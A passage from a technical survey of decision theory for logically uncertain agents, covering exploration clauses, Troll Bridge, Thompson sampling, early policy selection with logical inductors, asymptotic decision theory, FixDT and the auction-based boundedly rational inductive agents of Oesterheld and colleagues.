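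Demski worries more generally about solutions that weaken the agent's response to proofs. Responding to proofs more fully would improve the agent's beliefs by ordinary standards but make its decisions worse, and those standards provide no stopping point. Demski would prefer an agent whose expectations about its options match its conditional expectations in real situations but may differ from them inside a hypothetical like the first step of the proof. Such an agent could have a proof of X and still expect crossing to go well, so the first step would fail. Demski had not yet constructed such an agent.

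### Thompson sampling

In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel named one method, Thompson sampling, that seemed to have no exploration behaviour for a troll to target. The agent chooses each action with a probability equal to its credence that the action is best. In practice, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and does whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as a widely used way of balancing immediate performance against learning, and *Thompson Sampling* (Hartford, 2019) traces the rule to a 1933 proposal for assigning treatments to patients.

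A commenter objected that Thompson sampling still randomizes, so a troll can still punish it. Appel replied that Troll Bridge requires two separate causes of crossing, the belief that crossing is best and an exploration step, whereas Thompson sampling has only one rule. But Appel conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses without ranking crossing highest.

Suppose an agent facing this troll considers only two hypotheses, that crossing always pays 1, which it believes with probability r, and that crossing always pays 0. It then crosses with probability r, and crossing has the higher expected payoff when r is above 0.5. An agent that starts at r = 0.7 crosses safely the first time, rules out the second hypothesis and crosses every day after that. An agent that starts at r = 0.3 sees an explosion the first time it crosses, rules out the first hypothesis and never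 crosses again. As with the exploration clause, the agent's initial belief determines its permanent behavior.

Thompson sampling isn't safe around irreversible actions either. An agent that assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that pressing an unknown button is best will press it with probability 1%, even if the button destroys the world under every other hypothesis.

### Whether an agent would remove its exploration clause

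Given these dangers, Appel expects that any agent able to rewrite its own code would delete its exploration clause as it matured. By the agent's own estimates, exploring sometimes means taking a worse action than the best available one, and perhaps a catastrophic one. AIXI's expected reward, for example, is higher under its usual policy than under the same policy with exploration added.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent would keep exploration steps if it could recognise that they were useful. The commenter likened these steps to the chicken rule, which helps a proof-based agent reason about its alternatives without ever being triggered. An agent that understood this would have a reason to keep the rule. The commenter compared the choice to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where what someone would do in one situation affects how they fare in another. An agent might also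 keep the rule in general but drop it in cases like Troll Bridge.

The comparison with the chicken rule is limited because an agent using a logical inductor has to actually explore, which lowers its payoff. In the five-and-ten problem with ε = 0.02, the exploration clause lowers the agent's payoff by 0.01 a day once its prices are right. Suppose the payoffs will one day be swapped with probability p, and an agent without the clause would never notice. After the swap, that agent would lose 0.5 a day. In the long run, the agent should keep the clause if 0.5p is greater than 0.01, that is, if p is above 2%. If exploring could destroy the world, the same calculation would favour deleting the clause.

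A property "tiles" if agents preserve it when they modify themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. It notes that Löb's theorem, which made such results difficult for agents that act on proofs, is not the same obstacle for agents that reason with probabilities. An agent with an exploration clause is a harder case because it sometimes acts against its own estimates.

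The agent would also need reliable estimates of p and of the other consequences of deleting the clause. But an agent that still has its clause has never deleted it, so its conditional expectation for deleting it may be as unreliable as for any other action it has never taken. If deleting the clause is one of its daily options, the clause guarantees that the agent will eventually delete it, whatever it expects to happen.

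## Choosing a policy from an earlier state of the inductor

To learn what it would earn by being predictable, the agent needs experiments that the predictor can foresee but its own inductor can't. *Predictable Exploration* (Demski, 2017) proposes that the agent choose using an inductor that has run for less time.

### Choosing in two stages

On day n, the agent first runs the inductor only up to an earlier day f(n), for example log₂ n rounded down. It uses the prices from that day to choose a policy, which is a rule for turning prices into an action. It then runs the inductor on to day n and applies the policy to the later prices. On day 1,024, for instance, it might use the prices from day 10 to choose between taking the 5, taking the 10, and comparing conditional expectations on day 1,024. Just running the inductor for less time would make the agent more predictable but less intelligent.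 Choosing a policy lets the agent still use information from the longer run.

The agent explores among policies instead of actions. If the early price of "the agent uses policy π" is below ε, it uses π. Otherwise it uses the policy with the highest conditional expectation. On day f(n), traders can't foresee the exploration, for the same reason that they can't predict a diagonal sentence, and this keeps the conditional expectations accurate. But anything with time to run the inductor to day f(n) can check whether the price was below ε. If f grows slowly enough, this includes the inductor itself by day n, and any predictor that computes for much longer than the agent's first stage.

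Demski, writing as abramdemski, later worked out the proposal more formally. Because n is so large, the market on day f(n) may not yet trade sentences about day n. It instead estimates how well each policy does on an unspecified day x with f(x) = f(n). If f(n) is log₂ n rounded down, the agent uses the prices of day 10 on days 1,024 to 2,047, and on day one million it still uses the prices of day 19. The agent therefore takes a very long time to learn which policies are good.

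The list of policies also has to start small, because a policy could be any program that reads the market, and no early market could evaluate them all. If the list grows too fast, most of the estimates are poor, and the policy with the highest estimate is likely to be overrated. A trader can correct the estimates if the list grows slowly enough for it to find the policies with high estimates and bet that they are overrated. Demski expects that some rate of growth works but didn't calculate one. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that policies based on a few key beliefs would already achieve a lot, but doesn't specify which beliefs to include.

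### A predictor that the agent can simulate

Suppose the predictor in Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem runs the inductor to day g(n), which is later than f(n) but earlier than n:

U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_{g(n)}(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

This is an Agent Simulates Predictor problem, since by day n the agent can look up the prediction. With three policies to choose from and ε = 0.01, the payoffs are:

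| Policy | Predictor's price for the 5 | Usual payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 5 | about 1 | 0.105 |
| Take the 10 | about 0 | 0.010 |
| Explore and compare actions on day n | about 0.01 | 0.011 |

By day g(n), the predictor has had time to learn which policy the agent is using, even if the agent is only exploring it. Each trial of "take the 5" therefore earns about ten times as much as a trial of the other policies, so the agent usually follows that policy. On day n the agent could still gain 0.005 by taking the 10, but its policy no longer depends on that comparison. The method also works when the predictor uses the agent's own day-n prices.

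Suppose a predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box whenever it assigns at least 95% probability to the agent taking only that box. The agent's best policy is then to take only the opaque box slightly more than 95% of the time, using diagonal sentences as its source of randomness. At 96%, it averages $1,000,040 a day, because it also collects the other $1,000 on 4% of days.

An agent that searches for proofs can't easily copy this method. In a comment on the 2017 proposal, Demski considers a predictor that uses a stronger proof system than the agent's and fills the box if it proves that the agent takes one box. An agent that stopped thinking early would take one box and get the million, but it would need to know when to stop. It must stop early enough that the predictor can prove what it does, but late enough that it can verify that the predictor, in its limited time, makes no false predictions.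 Demski thinks it very unlikely that any length of proof search meets both conditions. A logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger system's predictions to some extent, so there probably is a suitable time for it to stop.

Another commenter described ordinary exploration as cutting every link between the agent and whatever predicts it. This helps a traveller who wants to avoid Death in Damascus, but it hurts an agent in Newcomb's problem. An agent that chooses policies can be either predictable or unpredictable, since it can predictably choose a policy whose actions are hard to predict. Demski pointed out that exploring only predictable actions would not be enough, because the agent would never learn when randomizing helps.

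### A bit that the predictor doesn't know

Garrabrant constructed a problem in which exploring actions fails even if the predictor foresees every exploration. On each day there is a random bit b_n, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit by day n. The predictor has a much more powerful inductor, Q, but learns the bit only much later. It can, however, work out what the agent would do with either value. The payoff is

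U_n = (A_n + b_n × 100 × Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

The large reward is available only when the bit is 1, and it depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0. There are four simple policies:

| Action if the bit is 0 | Action if the bit is 1 | Payoff if 0 | Payoff if 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |
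| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.0550 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

An agent that explores actions on day n ends up with the policy in the top row. When the bit is 0, the predictor's price has no effect on the payoff, so exploring the 5 only lowers the payoff by 0.005. When the bit is 1, the predictor's price is about a situation that didn't occur, and exploring the 5 today doesn't change that price. So the agent learns to take the 10 in both cases. Without the bit, the agent would have learned to take the 5 with the same predictor.

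Choosing the policy early avoids this. On day f(n) the deductive process hasn't yet published b_n, so the inductor assigns each value of the bit a probability of one half and estimates each policy's payoff as the average over the two values. The agent learns to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1, and earns nearly six times as much.

Garrabrant considers the problem important even though it looks contrived. People with nothing to hide sometimes refuse to answer a question, even though others may think less of them, so that a refusal gives nothing away when they do have a secret. Poker players similarly have to consider what they would have done with other cards. The agent's decision rule is also unstable. Before learning the bit, an agent that knows it will take the 10 either way would rather commit itself to the 5, so it would want to replace the rule.

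Updateless decision theory solves the problem for an ordinary Bayesian agent. The agent follows the policy that looks best according to its prior, the beliefs it had before seeing the bit. A logical inductor has no such prior, so Demski's proposal uses the inductor's early prices instead.

### Cooperating slightly more than the opponent

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates invites defection. Demski suggests that the agent instead try being NicerBot, the slightly generous imitator. An opponent with time to run the agent's first stage can see that the agent is using NicerBot and will cooperate more if the opponent does.

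Take the earlier payoffs, with 0.6 each for mutual cooperation and 0.2 each for mutual defection. If the opponent cooperates with probability c and NicerBot with probability c + 0.05, the opponent earns

0.24 + 0.59c − 0.2c²

as long as c is at most 0.95. This rises from 0.24 at c = 0 to 0.62 at c = 0.95. Above 0.95, NicerBot already cooperates every time, so further cooperation only costs the opponent money. The opponent's best response is therefore to cooperate 95% of the time, which gives the agent 0.57 instead of the 0.2 from mutual defection. The early prices come to reflect this, and the agent starts using NicerBot when it isn't exploring too.

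However, this works only against opponents that respond to the policy. An ordinary exploring agent still defects, and NicerBot then earns 0.19, slightly less than if it had always defected. (The small loss shows that a defector can't exploit NicerBot very much.)

A more sophisticated opponent can do better than respond to each policy separately. It can defect whenever it sees NicerBot and cooperate only with a more generous policy, teaching the agent to be generous. For example, the opponent might hold out for a policy that adds 50 percentage points:

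| Agent's policy | Opponent cooperates | Agent earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| NicerBot, adding 5 points | 95% of the time | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| NicerBot, adding 5 points | never | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Generous version, adding 50 points | 50% of the time | 0.30 | 0.80 |

An opponent that always gives its best response behaves as in the first row. The sophisticated opponent accepts 0.24 for a while, as in the second row, until the agent finds that the generous version earns more. From then on, the opponent gets 0.80 a day.

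Demski suggests that more stages might help, with a still earlier inductor deciding how to choose the policy. It is unclear what happens when two agents both choose policies early. If one uses NicerBot, the other gains by cooperating slightly less. A pair of NicerBots is therefore not in equilibrium, though Demski thinks their behaviour would plausibly stay near it.

### How early is early enough

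The first stage has to come before the agent learns whatever its policy should not depend on. Suppose a designer runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant flowers, which the agent would rather not do but prefers to never existing. Demski argues that the agent will choose to plant them only if it makes the choice before it can infer that it exists. If the deductive process starts with axioms about the agent, there is no such time. Likewise, if a digit of π replaces the random bit in Garrabrant's problem, choosing early helps only if the digit is too hard to compute by day f(n).

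A slower-growing f covers more of these cases, but it also makes the agent rely on worse beliefs, because a logical inductor guarantees almost nothing about its prices on early days. In theory, a poorly informed early stage could choose the policy of thinking longer before deciding, but *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* observes that this requires early beliefs that at least reflect how unreliable they are.

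Richard Ngo, commenting on Demski's formal version, asked whether an earlier state, from day f(f(n)), could be used to choose how to use the state from day f(n). Martín Soto replied that adding stages protects the agent against learning too much, but leaves it more exposed to silly decisions made at the earliest stage. Soto considers the general problem unsolvable, because an agent would need to know in advance which information it should use. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto adds that agents with different initial beliefs will disagree about which information to use. Letting an action depend on later information helps the agent respond well to others, but sometimes also lets them exploit it. Demski would rather consult human intuitions about which information to ignore.

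Choosing early also gives an agent an advantage over agents that choose later. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would like to go straight while the other swerves. An agent that commits to going straight can force a later chooser to swerve. But if both agents try to commit first, each decides with less and less information about the other, and they may crash. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". It argues that players need experience to learn which equilibrium they are in, and an early choice is made without that experience.

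The proposal doesn't solve Troll Bridge either. A slowly growing f delays the proof that leads the agent to stay off the bridge, but the first stage eventually finds it.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory, which dates from late 2016, evaluates whole strategies using a list of functions called embedders instead of expectations conditional on the agent's action. Each embedder takes a strategy as input and returns the payoff that the strategy would supposedly earn. Because an embedder is a computation, the deductive process can work out its result for "take the 10" even on days when the agent takes the 5. Bets about the result therefore settle whichever action the agent takes, and an enforcing trader that got it wrong would lose money.

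The agent still has to find out which embedder describes its real situation. It applies a "reality filter", which keeps an embedder only if inserting the agent itself gives the payoff the agent can actually expect. It then picks the remaining embedder with the highest achievable payoff and follows that embedder's best strategy.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose one embedder correctly assigns 0.5 to taking the 5 and 1 to taking the 10, while another assigns 0.5 to taking the 5 and 0 to taking the 10. If the agent is taking the 5, both pass the filter. The correct embedder has the higher achievable payoff, so the agent follows it, takes the 10 and earns 1. The wrong embedder then fails the filter because it assigns 0 to taking the 10.

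The theory also handles an agent that can simulate its predictor. The correct embedder inserts the strategy into both the prediction and the action, so always taking one box yields $1 million and always taking both yields $1,000.

The agent has no exploration clause, but it still has to learn by trying actions, and its optimism determines which ones it tries. If an embedder wrongly gives some action the highest payoff, the agent may have to take that action to discover the error. This can go on forever if the list of embedders is infinite. Suppose that in the kth embedder, a button gives k electric shocks and then pays out forever. However many shocks the agent has had, some embedder still implies that the payouts will start with the next press. The same optimism could lead an agent to press a fatal button.

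*Where Does ADT Go Wrong* raises a further problem for an agent that uses the theory to play chicken against a copy of itself. It describes an embedder called the spoofer, in which the opponent believes it faces whichever strategy one inserts. If one inserts "always go straight", the opponent learns to swerve, so going straight looks excellent. The spoofer still passes the filter, because it describes the real game exactly when the agent itself is inserted. Both copies then follow the spoofer, go straight and crash. The proposed repair is to run the filter on the strategy the agent finally selects instead of on the agent itself.

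A later defence of the theory argued that the spoofer would fail the filter once the crashes began. Critics replied that it would keep passing, because it also predicts the crashes when one inserts the agent itself. Both sides agreed that one condition in the original theory would exclude the spoofer, namely that an embedder must give similar payoffs to strategies that converge on the same action.

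*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) acknowledges that excluding the spoofer isn't enough. Suppose going straight gives a payoff of 1 if the opponent swerves and 0 if it doesn't, and swerving gives 0.8. A "copy" embedder inserts the strategy for both players. The best available strategy under this embedder is to swerve 90% of the time, which has an expected payoff of 0.81. A "delusion" embedder inserts the strategy for only one player and leaves the real agent as the opponent.

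If the agent always followed the copy embedder, its opponent would swerve 90% of the time, and the delusion embedder would assign going straight a value of 0.9. So the agent sometimes follows the delusion embedder instead, settling at about 10% of the time. The opponent then swerves 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and both embedders give a value of 0.81. But the opponent is an exact copy, so both players follow the delusion embedder at the same times and crash. The agent's actual average is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

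A second filter fixes this problem. It compares the payoff from inserting an action with the payoff from inserting the agent itself, given that the agent follows the embedder recommending that action. For going straight under the delusion embedder, the two payoffs are about 0.81 and 0, so the embedder fails the filter.

This filter uses conditional expectations, so an enforcing trader could keep the agent from ever following some embedder. To prevent this, the filter multiplies any discrepancy by the probability that the agent follows the embedder. An embedder that the agent almost never follows can then pass the filter despite a bad conditional expectation, and the agent judges it by inserting actions.

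*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* proves that an agent with both filters does as well, on average in the long run, as an agent that knew the correct embedder from the start. The proof assumes that the list of embedders is finite, that outcomes don't come in long misleading runs, and that a correct embedder passes both filters. The last assumption is hard to guarantee, especially if the list grows over time.

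Asymptotic decision theory also fails on problems like Garrabrant's hidden bit, because it evaluates strategies after the agent has learned the bit. One suggested remedy is to use a small amount of computation to choose which strategy to imitate, and a large amount to run it. This again raises the question of how early to choose.

### Choosing among self-confirming beliefs

An agent could also choose its beliefs directly. FixDT (fixed-point decision theory), which Demski described in 2023, is meant for situations in which beliefs affect what happens. The agent starts with a function b that takes a set of probabilities p and returns the probabilities that would be accurate if the agent adopted p. It considers only fixed points, where b(p) = p, and adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

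In the version of Newcomb's problem where the payoff depends on the same prices, the program that does what the inductor predicts gets 0.105 if the price for the 5 is 1 and 0.010 if it is 0. Both prices are self-confirming, so a logical inductor might give either, but FixDT chooses 1.

Learning b from experience is difficult. Suppose the agent's function is a weighted average of two hypotheses. One describes this program correctly. The other wrongly predicts that the accurate probability of taking the 5 is always half the probability the agent assigns to it. If the wrong hypothesis has more than two thirds of the weight, the average has only one fixed point, at 0, and the agent always takes the 10. Both hypotheses predict this, so the wrong one never loses weight.

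The agent can't test a probability of 1 without adopting beliefs it expects to be inaccurate, which FixDT forbids. Learning also moves the agent away from a fixed point if beliefs near that point cause events that push them further from it. The agent can therefore expect to learn only the fixed points that attract nearby beliefs, and those may be the worst available.

Demski compares the wrong hypothesis to a trader whose bets on an untaken action never settle. Demski thinks the bounded rational inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues may be the best remedy for this problem, but has no specific proposal for combining them with FixDT.

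## Testing promises in place of pricing untaken actions

The enforcing trader survives because a logical inductor must price what an untaken action would yield, and nothing ever tests that price. Oesterheld and colleagues designed an agent that needs no such price, the boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA). It considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. The agent tests a promise only by following the recommendation, and it keeps following the hypotheses that promise the most and deliver.

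### The criterion

On each day t, the agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one, and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given. Like Garrabrant's agent, a BRIA pursues only the current day's reward.

Each day, the agent chooses an option and gives an estimate e_t of the reward it will receive. A hypothesis likewise recommends an option and promises a reward h_t each day. The agent considers some class of hypotheses, such as all those computable within a certain time limit. To be a BRIA for that class, it must meet two requirements.

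The first condition, no overestimation, requires the average of e_t − r_t over the first T days to be at or below zero in the limit as T grows. This is easy to meet on its own, for example by always estimating 0.

The second is coverage. The agent rejects a hypothesis on any day when h_t is greater than e_t, and it needs evidence against the hypothesis if it does this infinitely often. Each hypothesis has a test set, which contains only days when the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record is the sum of r_t − h_t over the tests so far. The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely often, or if the record, as it stands on the days of rejection, falls towards minus infinity.

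In the five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis is "take the 10 and get 1". Every test confirms it exactly, so its record is always 0. The record is also 0 if the agent never tests it, so the agent can't keep rejecting it untested. From some day on, the agent's estimate must therefore be 1. To meet the first requirement, the agent must then earn 1 on average, which means taking the 10 on all but a vanishing share of days.

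### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction every day. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives the small allowance described earlier, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit.

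To leave room for exaggerated promises, let the 5 pay 0.25 and the 10 pay 0.50. Suppose there are three hypotheses:

- "Five" recommends the 5, promises 0.25 and starts with 0.50.
- "Ten" recommends the 10, promises 0.50 and starts with only 0.18.
- "Boaster" recommends the 5, promises 1 and starts with 1.00.

If each receives an allowance of 0.04 a round, the auction goes as follows:

| Round | Five bids | Ten bids | Boaster bids | Action | Reward |
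|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 10 | 0.50 |

Boaster loses most of its wealth in the first round. Ten wins in round 4 with a bid of 0.30, receives 0.50, and can afford its full promise from then on. Boaster saves its allowance until round 10, wins once and loses its savings again. As the allowances shrink, Boaster takes longer to save for each new test.

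An enforcing trader has no counterpart here. A hypothesis that assigns the 10 no value can't lower Ten's bid. It can keep the agent from taking the 10 only by promising more than 0.50 for the 5, and then it loses more than 0.25 each time it wins.

The allowances also limit how much the agent overestimates. In the example given earlier, the allowances for all hypotheses total about 24 over the first million days. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed this, so it averages at most about 0.000024 a day.

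The auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses themselves. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld contrasted this with the standard logical inductor's slow search for prices. But a BRIA can't be as fast as its hypotheses unless it eventually estimates the maximum reward of 1 whenever it has a choice. If it were, one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice each day, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often without testing it.

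### Why hypotheses have to make promises

A simpler agent might test several policies and adopt the one with the highest average reward, but it may test them on different kinds of days. Suppose the options are 0.2 and 0.4 on odd days and 0.6 and 0.9 on even days, where each number is the reward for choosing that option. One policy always takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above one half, or the larger number if neither is above one half. If the agent tests the first policy on odd days and the second on even days, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so it adopts the second policy, which is worse.

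Promises prevent this because each hypothesis is tested against its own forecasts. The first policy can promise 0.9 on even days and deliver it, while the second can deliver only 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues note that testing the policies at random times, as in a randomized trial, would also remove the bias, but this requires a source of randomness independent of the problem.

### An offer that depends on the choice

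The Simplified Adversarial Offer shows what happens without such a source. The agent can take a sure 1/2, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure 1/2 on this problem and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that takes the second option therefore gets 0.

A deterministic agent that knows every logical truth and always takes the best option can't exist in this problem. If it takes the sure 1/2, the other option is worth 1, which is better. If it takes the other option, that option is worth 0, so the sure 1/2 was better.

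A BRIA avoids this difficulty because it never has to value the option it doesn't take. The hypothesis "take the sure option and get 1/2" is always correct, so the agent's estimate is eventually at least 1/2 every day. The agent must then receive at least 1/2 on average. Since the other option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent takes the sure option on all but a fraction of days that tends to zero. The agent occasionally tests a hypothesis that promises 1 for the other option, but gets 0 each time.

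This agent does badly by a common standard of learning, which requires average regret to tend to zero. Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight, with the payoffs of all options held fixed. On the days when the BRIA took the sure 1/2, the other option "would have" yielded 1, so the BRIA's average regret is about 1/2.

No deterministic agent can meet this demand. If it takes the sure option on a share s of days, it earns s/2 on average. In hindsight, always taking the sure option would have earned 1/2, and always taking the other would have earned s. The agent's average regret is therefore lowest at s = 1/2, where it is 1/4. There the agent earns 1/4, half as much as the BRIA.

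Low regret becomes possible if the agent can toss coins that the offer doesn't depend on. Suppose it takes the sure option with probability p, and a separate run of its program, with separate coins, determines what the other option pays. The agent then earns p/2 + (1 − p)p on average. At p = 1/2, both options are worth 1/2 on average, so the agent has no regret, but it earns 0.5 when it could earn 0.5625 with p = 3/4.

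### Whether rational agents must randomize

Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents can almost always randomize independently, since an adversary would need the machine's exact state and inputs as well as its source code to predict the draws. They still object to a theory of rationality that depends on independent randomness, because an agent could face a situation where it isn't available.

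Their stronger objection is that minimizing regret can mean minimizing earnings. Suppose an environment reads the probability p with which the agent takes option a₁. Option a₁ pays 1/4 + p/2, and option a₂ pays p/4 more than that. The agent's expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4,

which rises from 1/4 at p = 0 to 3/4 at p = 1. Its expected regret is p²/4, which is lowest at p = 0. An agent that minimizes regret therefore always takes a₂ and earns a third of what it could.

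This is a version of Newcomb's problem, and someone who favours taking both boxes will reply that a₂'s payoff is never lower than a₁'s. That reply is weaker than usual here because the environment responds to p itself, so an agent that can set p can increase both payoffs by raising it. Another of their examples avoids the dispute by giving both actions the same payoff, 1/4 + p/2. Every agent then has zero regret, including one that never takes a₁ and gets 1/4 instead of 3/4.

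These examples count against regret as a standard of rationality, but not against randomizing. Icard describes an agent that has to guess whether a coin's chance of landing heads is 99% or 90% and can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic agent guesses 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on, and after 200 tosses it is right only 57% of the time. An agent that switches back to 99% with a probability of about 3% after each head is right at least 77% of the time. A theory that forbade randomizing would therefore also be wrong, but Oesterheld and colleagues object only to theories that require it.

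Garrabrant's exploration clause gets its unpredictability from the inductor's own prices, so the worry about availability doesn't apply to it, but the worry about earnings does. In the Newcomb problem where the agent's own inductor makes the prediction, the exploring agent learns to take the 10 and loses most of its possible payoff, much like the agent that minimizes regret.

### Guaranteed payoffs and one-boxing

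A theorem in the BRIA paper generalizes the argument about the sure 1/2. Suppose an efficient procedure outputs, for each day, an option and a number L_t such that taking that option yields a reward of at least L_t. Then, in the limit, a BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses earns at least the average of the L_t. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends that option and promises L_t each day. Its record can never be negative, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.

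Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that a BRIA learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is always right, taking one box always yields $1 million, and taking both yields $1,000. By the theorem, the agent must average at least $1 million in the limit, so it takes one box almost every day.

A related theorem covers payoffs that match what was promised only on average, as long as nobody with the agent's computing power can predict which days will pay more. For instance, a BRIA learns to prefer a sure payoff of 0.6 to a payoff equal to a remote binary digit of π, if such digits are as unpredictable as they seem. The theorem also covers a predictor that errs unpredictably on 1% of days, whichever option the agent takes, in which case taking one box pays $990,000 on average.

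In both cases, the payoff has to hold on the days when the agent is only testing. It may not hold if the predictor can't foresee tests. In Garrabrant's problem, taking the 5 pays (5 + 100p)/1000, where p is the inductor's price for "the agent takes the 5". If the agent usually takes the 10 and p is close to 0, a test of the 5 pays about 0.005. The guaranteed payoffs are 0.005 for the 5 and 0.010 for the 10, so the theorem guarantees the agent only 0.010.

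The habit of taking the 10 can therefore last, since a hypothesis that promises 0.1 for the 5 fails every test and the agent may reject it forever. The agent can't keep taking the 5, however, because with p near 1, a hypothesis that promises 0.108 for the 10 passes its tests, which yield almost 0.110. The agent would have to raise its estimate to 0.108, but no habit earns more than 0.105 on average.

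If the agent can see p before it chooses, the theorem even implies that it takes the 10. The hypothesis "take the 10 and get (10 + 100p)/1000" is always exactly right, so the agent must earn at least that much on average. It earns 0.005 less on each day it takes the 5, so the share of such days must tend to zero.

A predictor with somewhat more computing time than the agent can run the auction and see which hypothesis will win. It then foresees every test, and the agent learns to take the 5. A BRIA therefore learns to take one box only with the same kind of predictor that the exploring agent needs.

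### Games between two BRIAs

In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs (0.6 each for mutual cooperation, 0.2 each for mutual defection and 1 for a lone defector), a player can secure 0.2 by defecting, whatever the other does. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a folk theorem, a result that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. If a pattern of play gives both players more than they can secure by a fixed action, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, two BRIAs always earn at least what they can secure by a fixed action, provided they consider some very simple hypotheses.

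Mutual cooperation is one such pattern. In the proof, the two agents coordinate their tests. For example, they might both cooperate on 90% of days and estimate 0.5 every day. They reserve the remaining days for testing hypotheses that promise more than 0.5, and while one agent tests, the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defection therefore earns only 0.2 in every test, less than it promised. The agents earn at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 on average, so they don't overestimate.

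This is possible because the criterion requires infinitely many tests of a persistently rejected hypothesis but doesn't fix their timing. For the same reason, cooperation isn't guaranteed. If the tests of defection instead fall on days when the other agent cooperates, defection yields 1 and passes them.

Oesterheld explained to Filan that two exact copies converge to cooperation, because a hypothesis that wins one auction with a plan to defect also wins the other. But hypotheses might act differently in the two auctions, for instance by using a detail that only one agent has access to, which would break the cooperation. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. Oesterheld was unsure whether cooperation can arise without fine-tuning the auctions to be exact copies.

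### Testing is still exploration

A BRIA has to keep testing hypotheses that have done badly, since any of them might only have been unlucky. Oesterheld compared this with how a logical inductor tests traders. An inductor can give an untried trader a tiny budget and track how its bets turn out, with almost no effect on prices. An agent must either follow a recommendation or not, so each test takes up a whole decision.

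The exploration clause makes the agent take an action when the inductor considers it improbable, even if nobody expects a high reward from it. A BRIA tests an option only when some hypothesis promises a higher reward than the agent expects to get. In the original five-and-ten problem, where taking the 10 gives the maximum reward of 1, a BRIA can eventually stop testing, because no hypothesis can promise more than 1. An agent with a fixed exploration rate would continue to take the 5 from time to time, forever.

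The difference gives little protection when the agent expects less than the maximum, as it does in most problems. The class of all efficient hypotheses includes one that promises 1 for pressing an unknown button. This hypothesis eventually saves enough to win the auction, and the agent presses the button. The hypothesis loses its wealth only afterward, which is too late if pressing the button destroys the world.

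Each test also lasts only one day, so a hypothesis can't show what keeping up a habit for many days would earn. Oesterheld suggested an extension, not yet analysed in detail, in which an auction's winner also receives a share of later rewards. But a hypothesis with a plan for the next 100 days would have to account for a reckless rival outbidding it on day 50.

### Market beliefs and worst-case guarantees

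*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) returns to an agent that forms beliefs in a market, but the agent's experiments are now chosen for what it can learn from them. The paper is part of infra-Bayesianism, an approach in which a hypothesis may leave part of the world unspecified. For each action, a model gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes. The environment may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice may change each time and depend on the past.

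Aryal and colleagues give an example with two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and nobody knows how the environment picks within these ranges. The second machine guarantees an average of at least 0.4, the highest guarantee available. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against such guarantees, so an agent that averages 0.4 has no regret, even if the first machine would have paid more. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent has no regret by this measure if it gets the sure 1/2, which a deterministic agent can do.

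Their algorithm forms beliefs by running a prediction market partly inspired by logical inductors. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts fall outside the model's sets. There is also a pessimistic bettor that profits if the market overestimates rewards, which serves much the same purpose as the no-overestimation requirement for a BRIA. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. As a result, no bettor can profit reliably, so the market can't keep making errors that would enrich one.

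If one of 1,000 models is true, then with 99.9% probability the market's total inaccuracy relative to that model stays below about 14.5, however many rounds there are. The inaccuracy in a round is the expected squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the forecast and the nearest distribution the model allows. Total overestimation of rewards can grow, but no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

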